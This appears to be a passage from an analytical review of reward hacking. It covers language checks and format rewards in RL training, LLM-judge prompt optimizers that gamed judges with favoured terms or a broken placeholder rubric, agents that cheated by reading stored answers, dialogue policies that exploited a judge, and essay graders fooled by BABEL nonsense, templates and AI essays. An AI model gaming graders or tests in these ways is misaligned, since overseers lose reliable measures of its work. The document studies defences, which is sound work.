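A classifier that returns only one language would probably label a French response with some English words as "French", earning it Mistral's full bonus. To detect such mixing, Radoła and colleagues tried accepting every language that the classifier GlotLID gave a probability above 10%. This identified exactly the right languages in only 9% of mixed texts, and it lowered accuracy on single-language texts from 98% to 94%. Training on single words as well as sentences helps with short texts. A similar classifier that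 they trained this way gave a word's correct language a mean probability of 0.50, compared with GlotLID's 0.31.

Both studies tested ordinary prose, conversation and social media posts, so they give no error rates for mathematics or program code. Variable names, programming keywords and formula commands use Latin letters and often English words, so a correct Thai solution full of formulas could look partly English. Mistral avoids this by removing formulas and code before classification. But a solution that consists mostly of formulas may then leave only a few words to classify, which brings back the problem with short texts. The language check also doesn't cover the removed text, so it would miss an exploit inside a boxed answer, which is part of a formula.

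A very strict rule turns a small error rate per word into a large error rate per answer. If a tool wrongly assigns one word in a thousand to another language, and its errors are independent, a rule against any foreign word would reject 63% of legitimate 1,000-word answers. A rule that allowed a small share of foreign words would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would let short foreign-language exploits through.

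### Valid format without useful content

R1-Zero's training included a format reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. It had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer, and DeepSeek said it was meant to make the reasoning easier to interpret and study. If every answer in a group is wrong but only some have the tags, GRPO reinforces the ones with tags. The policy can therefore learn the format from problems it can't solve, but the format reward reinforces a tagged exploit as much as a tagged honest attempt.

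*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes outputs that had the right form but added nothing. For several months, Wahi ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt, leaving the agent's parameters unchanged, and the system kept the versions that scored best. In one case, the agent reviewed contracts and explained its findings, and an LLM judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favored. The change was syntactically valid, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

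The size of that jump is uncertain. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and none was the right size to give both percentages, so the two were probably measured on different cases.

In an early prototype, the handling of badly formatted output created an exploit. The optimizer was improving the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning the required fields, and the parser filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Human ratings were closer to 3 on average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. A format validator should therefore treat malformed output as a failure and not assign a default score. In a case of the opposite mistake, a new prompt made an agent return its findings as a list instead of a single object, and the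 scoring script crashed although the findings were correct.

Wahi recommends four fixed checks on every proposed change to a prompt:

- It adds no more than one example.
- It edits no more than two instructions, or five if a separate diagnosis calls for restructuring.
- It does not tell the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
- The changed prompt still parses and still asks for the same output format.

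A language model reviews each change as well, but it cannot overrule a rejection by these checks. Wahi also recommends running agents without access to stored answers, keeping some test cases away from the optimizer, and including an impossible case in each test set. One set of 47 cases had included an impossible case by accident, because its expected answer was a mistake that no honest agent would give. Agents with access to files passed all 47, which exposed that they were cheating by using the stored answers. Without that access, the pass rate was 68.1%.

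Wahi counts 13 changes that the safeguards rejected or reversed over about 50 rounds of optimization. Six of these had passed both the fixed checks and the language model's review, and the system reversed them only after a new test showed a lower pass rate. One of the six had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two other changes were rejected for having too many examples, which may have been false alarms, because the optimizer's own instructions allowed up to three. The count also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

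Wahi reports no matching runs without the safeguards, so the count does not show how much the safeguards improved the final prompts. The four checks would probably have let the preamble of preferred terms through, since adding it takes only a short, valid edit. Withholding some cases from the optimizer would not help much either if the same judge graded them, because the preamble would raise their scores too.

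### New exploits after filtering

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a policy with 3 billion parameters to predict the next reply in everyday conversations. An LLM judge of the same size scored each prediction on how closely its meaning matched the real reply and how much of the real reply's information it included. The policy learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word, ask needless questions, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a reward based on length, but other exploits then appeared.

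These exploits were mostly fluent English, so a perplexity gate or language filter would have missed them. A length limit can stop long replies, but a short reply can still contain two alternatives. Gandhi and colleagues do not say which exploits came after which filter, how common they were, or what would have happened without the filters. Their account is weaker evidence than the controlled runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit and another replaced it, but it adds a case in which nobody had planted the exploits.

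In the main results, the judge's mean score, out of a maximum of 2, reached about 1.4 for a policy that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. But in a blind comparison with real replies, people never preferred a reply from either trained policy, whereas they preferred the original model's reply 36.5% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the judge with a different reward, the probability that the policy assigns to the real human reply. With this reward, a policy that reasoned first won 49.75% of comparisons. The reward also needed no special rule for missing tags, because the policy already assigned the real reply a low probability after badly formatted output. In this case, changing the reward worked where the filters had not, but the approach requires a real reply for comparison.

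*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), by contrast, reports good results with filters in place, though it cannot show that the filters produced them. Kale and Dhami trained models to recognize which tasks they can do. Each model writes tasks it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. In spot checks, the researchers noticed that the models had begun to write very simple or very complex tasks and to use wording that made agreement more likely.

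They responded with three filters. One rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones, another rejects tasks with words such as "image" or "video", which a text-only model easily identifies as infeasible, and the third rejects tasks with high perplexity under the original model. The perplexity filter seems poorly suited to catching very simple tasks, one of the exploits they describe, because such tasks are usually predictable and so have low perplexity. Examples from iteration 25 of 30 still include a request to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French and one for a definitive ranking of the causes of a mass extinction, supported by irrefutable evidence.

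Kale and Dhami report no run without the filters, no count of rejected tasks and no measure of exploitation before and after. Their main test also closely resembles the training reward, because the model again writes tasks and then judges whether they are feasible. On this test, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for a Llama model and from 39.2% to 48.3% for a Qwen model. A model could make similar gains just by learning to write more obvious tasks.

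An external set of answerable and unanswerable questions gives better evidence because the model does not write the questions. F1 on that set rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen. The training as a whole therefore seems to have taught the models something useful, but it is unclear how much, if anything, the filters contributed.

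## Advisory flags in automated essay scoring

Exam companies put filters around automatic graders long before anyone trained a language model against such a grader. The optimizers here are candidates who want a higher score, and the tutors and websites that advise them. The best-documented grader is e-rater, owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and TOEFL, a test of English. ETS's *Score Essays with e-rater Engine* dates e-rater's first operational use to 1999.

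### How e-rater scores an essay

e-rater computes about a dozen numbers from an essay and combines them in a linear regression that predicts the score a human would give. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features. They include errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, variety of sentences, word length, and how rare the vocabulary is.

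Two other features, organization and development, depend on the essay's discourse units, such as its thesis and main points. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, define organization as the logarithm of the number of units and development as the logarithm of their mean length. If an essay of W words has n units that cover the whole text, then

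log n + log(W/n) = log W.

Together, the two features largely measure length.

None of these numbers directly measures whether an argument makes sense. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, calls them proxies and compares them to a house full of books, whose owner is probably well read but may have had an interior decorator who bought the books by the foot. In honest essays, long words and clean grammar usually accompany good thinking, so the predictions agree well with human scores. A candidate can exploit this by supplying the long words and clean grammar without the good thinking.

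### Where the flags sit

ETS calls its filters advisories. Each one marks an essay whose e-rater score may be unreliable, for instance because the essay is off-topic, repetitive, or too short. Some respond to known exploits. Cahill and colleagues recount a 2001 study in which ETS invited experts to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and they could inflate a score just by repeating the same paragraphs. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that later versions of e-rater flagged such repetition and sent those essays straight to human raters.

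Yoon, Cahill and colleagues (2018), in *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications*, describe three points where a scoring system can filter essays. It can check the text on arrival for problems such as random typing or the wrong language. It can check again after computing the features, since a grammar parser may have failed or the essay may look unlike anything in the training data. It can also check the score if the scoring model estimates its own uncertainty.

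In high-stakes exams that use e-rater, a person reads each essay first. If that person finds it unscorable, a second person decides and e-rater gives no score. The remaining essays go through the automatic filters, and people score the ones the filters flag. Yoon and colleagues report figures from more than two million essays in an English test scored from 0 to 5.

| Reason for the flag | Share of essays | Mean final score |
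|---|---|---|
| Human reader found it unscorable | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| Automatic check for non-English text | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| Too unlike the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| An internal component was unreliable | 0.06% | 1.09 |

The dissimilarity check produces 92% of the automatic flags, and the essays it flags receive middling scores. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes flags reasonable essays. Because a person then scores them, the false alarms make some extra work for ETS but do candidates little harm. If a flag meant a score of zero, as it does in many training runs, the essays flagged by this check would lose an average of 2.65 points out of 5. The 0.02% figure for non-English text does not show how well that check would work alone, because a person has already removed most of the gibberish.

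Wrong flags do more harm when no person is available to score the response. Yoon and colleagues also tested filters on a practice test of spoken English that only a machine scores. The first version caught 80% of unscorable recordings, and 83% of its flags were correct. Adding a rule for unreliable speech recognition raised the catch rate to 90% but lowered the share of correct flags to 66%. The stricter filter also rejected 77 of 1,775 recordings that people could score, and those speakers would get no score. The machine's scores for these 77 recordings were off by 0.83 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.48 for the rest. The extra rule did find recordings that the machine scored badly, but many of the machine's errors were under a point.

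Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, tested how well e-rater's flags identified essays that the machine and human raters would score differently. Some flags did this more consistently than others across tasks and measures. They found relatively little scoring difficulty on three of the four tasks.

### Nonsense with a top score

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator in four weekly meetings to show that an essay's meaning did not affect its machine score. Given one to three keywords, the program writes a mostly grammatical essay full of rare words. One essay includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The generated essays got high scores from all four scoring engines the group could access, including e-rater.

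To test e-rater, Perelman paid for practice versions of the GRE's two essay tasks and submitted 38 BABEL essays. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Many combined the shuffled paragraphs of two generated essays, because longer essays seemed to score higher. Of the 16 essays that scored 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the 1,000-word limit.

Checks on form would not have stopped the BABEL essays. MY Access!, another engine that BABEL fooled, does not score essays with fewer than 50 words or fewer than three sentences, but a BABEL essay easily meets both requirements. The rule does exclude a sincere 59-word opinion about homework, one of the samples in MY Access!'s *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio* (2026), because it is all one sentence.

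### ETS's detector

Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, set out to detect BABEL essays. They generated about a thousand essays for each of 100 prompts from five writing tasks in three high-stakes exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5, and its existing advisories flagged none of them. A 2016 version with new features, including measures of coherence and grammaticality, lowered many scores to 3 on some tasks, but scores did not change on a task that asks candidates to compare two sources.

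The researchers compared the BABEL essays with about 97,000 honest essays on the same prompts, chosen to have similar e-rater scores. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to measure how well each of e-rater's own features separated the two groups. This distance is the largest difference between catch rate and false-alarm rate that any single threshold on a feature can achieve, so a value of 1 means perfect separation. Vocabulary sophistication reached 1.00 on all five tasks, and grammaticality reached at least 0.97. e-rater was therefore already computing features that could distinguish BABEL essays from honest ones, even as it gave the BABEL essays high scores. Cahill and colleagues explain that the scoring formula uses only the value of each feature, without considering whether that value is plausible for a real essay.

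The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on these features. It correctly classified every essay in a test set of 21,851 BABEL essays and 19,409 genuine ones. Cahill and colleagues then ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, the count for the source-comparison task alone.) Human raters had already marked 58 of the flagged essays unscorable or given them a zero. They had given 31 others a 1 and the remaining essay a 2.

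The false-alarm rate is excellent, and the sample was large and realistic. The catch rate is less informative because the same program generated the BABEL essays used for training and testing. An adaptive test would have involved changing the generator, perhaps by mixing in more common words, until its essays passed the detector. Using more common words might also have lowered the essays' scores, since e-rater rewards rare words, but the study did not test this.

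Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays scored lower on all five tasks, and on four of them the measure separated them well from honest essays, with distances from 0.90 to 0.98. On the source-comparison task the distance was only 0.60, so a threshold that caught 95% of BABEL essays would also flag at least 35% of honest ones. They call the measure promising but did not include it in the detector.

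### Perelman's reply

Perelman responded that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could run the generator in an exam. But students can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, and Perelman argues that test-preparation companies teach them to do so. The detector would almost certainly miss essays written this way. Perelman also points out that the new e-rater still gave the generated nonsense essays moderate to high scores, including almost all 5s on the source-comparison task.

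The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Cahill and colleagues write that a student is unlikely to produce nonsense text in an exam, and that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable writing would be harder to detect. They describe a cycle in which outsiders find weaknesses and developers fix them, and they call for features that measure meaning better.

The way ETS uses the scores is also a good defense. On the GRE, as Perelman describes the rules, a trained person scores each essay before e-rater does. If the two scores are close, the candidate gets their average. If not, ETS discards e-rater's score and has a second person score the essay. A BABEL essay with a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a person would therefore gain nothing. The experiments succeeded on a practice site where a machine did all the scoring. The detector can help there by returning a zero.

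The comparison with a human score stops large errors more reliably than small ones. If e-rater gives an essay half a point too much and ETS counts the scores as close, the candidate keeps a quarter of a point. Perelman cites an ETS study in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than people did. The ETS researchers suggested that one cause might be coaching schools where students memorize long passages. A person may notice that such a passage is slightly off-topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure.

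The evidence is less clear on how much a candidate can gain from vocabulary alone. In another ETS study, which both papers discuss, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. This evidence suggests that memorized passages are the more serious problem.

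### Memorized templates

A template is a memorized essay with gaps for the topic. One example from a website begins by noting "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank. The candidate fills the blank with a phrase from the question and continues with several hundred words of fluent, general prose. A gibberish check is unlikely to flag such an essay, just as perplexity filters in front of LLM judges missed fluent attacks.

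*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built for the Pearson Test of English, which candidates take for university admission, work and migration. The program compares short stretches of each essay with a list of known templates and with the question, allowing for small changes in wording. It then calculates the number and share of words in the essay that match neither. A random forest uses these measures to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates.

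The study used 319 essays that experts had labeled. In the test set of 106, the detector caught 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays, or 58%, and flagged none of the other 51. The researchers had chosen a strict threshold to avoid accusing honest candidates. With only 51 essays to test for false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Some of the essays the detector missed used templates that were not on the list. Others had less templated language, which the experts judged more severely than the detector did.

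People found the task difficult too. In a separate set of 4,000 essays, two human readings agreed 77% of the time on whether an essay was templated. Part of the difficulty is that a template looks like ordinary writing when a rater first sees it. The rater realizes that the essays, including the earlier ones, were templated only after reading nearly the same sentences several times.

After Pearson put the first detector into use, its detection rate steadily fell. The researchers looked at recent essays and social media and found that many candidates had switched to new templates, so the fall didn't necessarily mean that fewer were using them. Influencers were telling their followers that the "algorithm" had changed. Each updated detector raised the detection rate, which then fell until the next release. Samant and colleagues show this pattern over several months but withhold the percentages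 and dates, so how fast the rate fell is unknown.

This may be the clearest case outside the laboratory of adaptation to a filter. It also had a benefit, because writing better English may now be the easiest way past the filter for some candidates. The researchers report that online videos increasingly tell candidates to write about the question, put more than single words into the gaps, and check their grammar.

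Pearson has since added more human marking. *The PTE Now Has Human Raters*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, reports that people previously saw only responses that the scoring engine flagged as anomalous. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a person and the machine now both score the content of seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. A second person decides if their scores differ, and an essay can now reach a human marker even if no filter flags it.

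### Essays written by AI

Language models write fluent, well-organized essays on any topic, so candidates who can use one don't need templates. Zhong and colleagues had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE prompts. E-rater and professional GRE raters, who did not know that a machine had written the essays, scored them from 0 to 6.

| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
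| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Original Llama, 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

e-rater gave higher mean scores than the human raters for all ten models. The largest gap was for the weakest model, the original Llama. People gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. For the stronger models the gap was under a point, so comparing the two scores would not reliably expose it.

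In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026), a director of research at ETS, writes that these results do not mean e-rater is flawed. ETS trained it on human essays, in which good language usually went with good reasoning, and AI has weakened that connection. This explanation is fair, but it also describes how graders fail in reward hacking.

Hao proposes that screening before scoring also identify AI-written essays where the rules forbid AI, and says that detectors can do this accurately but will need updating as new models appear. This is mainly a problem for unsupervised writing, since test centers can block access to AI tools. Hao also wants future graders to give more weight to evidence and reasoning. Only this second proposal applies to training a language model, because a detector of AI text would flag everything the model writes, whether good or bad.

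### Sending flagged work to people

In spring 2024, a scoring engine graded 9.7 million written answers in Texas's reading and language arts tests, and people rescored about 28% of them. EdSurge's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024) reports that the state needed 2,000 human scorers that spring, down from 6,000 a year earlier.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes nine flags. Six give an essay an automatic zero with no human review, for example if it has fewer than nine words or is at least 80% copied from the test materials. In grade 3, 9.6% of essays were too short and 5.4% were copied. The agency gives no false-alarm rate for these flags, and one can't be calculated from the review process because people don't rescore the essays.

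The other three flags send answers to expert raters. One marks answers that are mostly words the engine never saw in training. In every grade, the experts gave at least 97% of these answers a zero, and the agency is considering whether they need human review. Another flag marks essays with odd scores, such as a very short essay that scored above the minimum. In grade 3, the experts gave only 8% of these essays a zero for ideas, so an automatic zero would have been wrong for the other 92%.

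People also rescore answers when the engine has low confidence in its score. These answers are harder to grade. In grade 10, the engine matched the human score for ideas on 33% of low-confidence essays, compared with 50% of randomly chosen ones.

The random sample, about 10% of all answers, is the most useful part of the design for studying what the filters miss, because it includes answers that no filter flagged. The published agreement figures don't count such misses, because they exclude answers that the raters marked as off-topic or otherwise unscorable. However, the agency says there were very few such answers in the sample it used to retrain the engine. The filters therefore seem to let little obvious junk through, though schoolchildren taking a state test probably have less reason to cheat than people applying for a visa.

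### How far the comparison with training goes

An exam candidate gets few attempts, pays for each, and waits for a score that combines many answers. The policy in a training run by Lyu and colleagues received 76,800 separate verdicts, so a filter that works for years in an exam might fail within hours in training.

But candidates share what they learn, so thousands of people can use a template that one person found. They can also reason about the grader, whereas a policy usually has to come across an exploit by chance. Perelman's group, for example, designed BABEL largely from ETS's published description of its grader's features. The decline in Pearson's detection rates shows that a large group of people can adapt even when feedback is slow and noisy.

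The exam companies' main advantage is that a person can score a flagged essay. This could work in training too, on a small scale. If a filter flagged 1% of the answers in a run like that of Lyu and colleagues, people would have to read about 770 answers. At the Texas rate of 28%, they would read more than 21,000, and commercial runs are far larger. Training also can't easily wait for a human verdict at every step, so people would have to review the flagged answers later.

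A random sample is cheaper and can reveal exploits that no filter flags. If 1% of a policy's answers use an exploit, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reader would still have to recognize the exploit, and Pearson's raters often recognized a template only after seeing it several times. A developer would therefore do better to have one person read many answers from the same stage of training together than to divide them among many readers.
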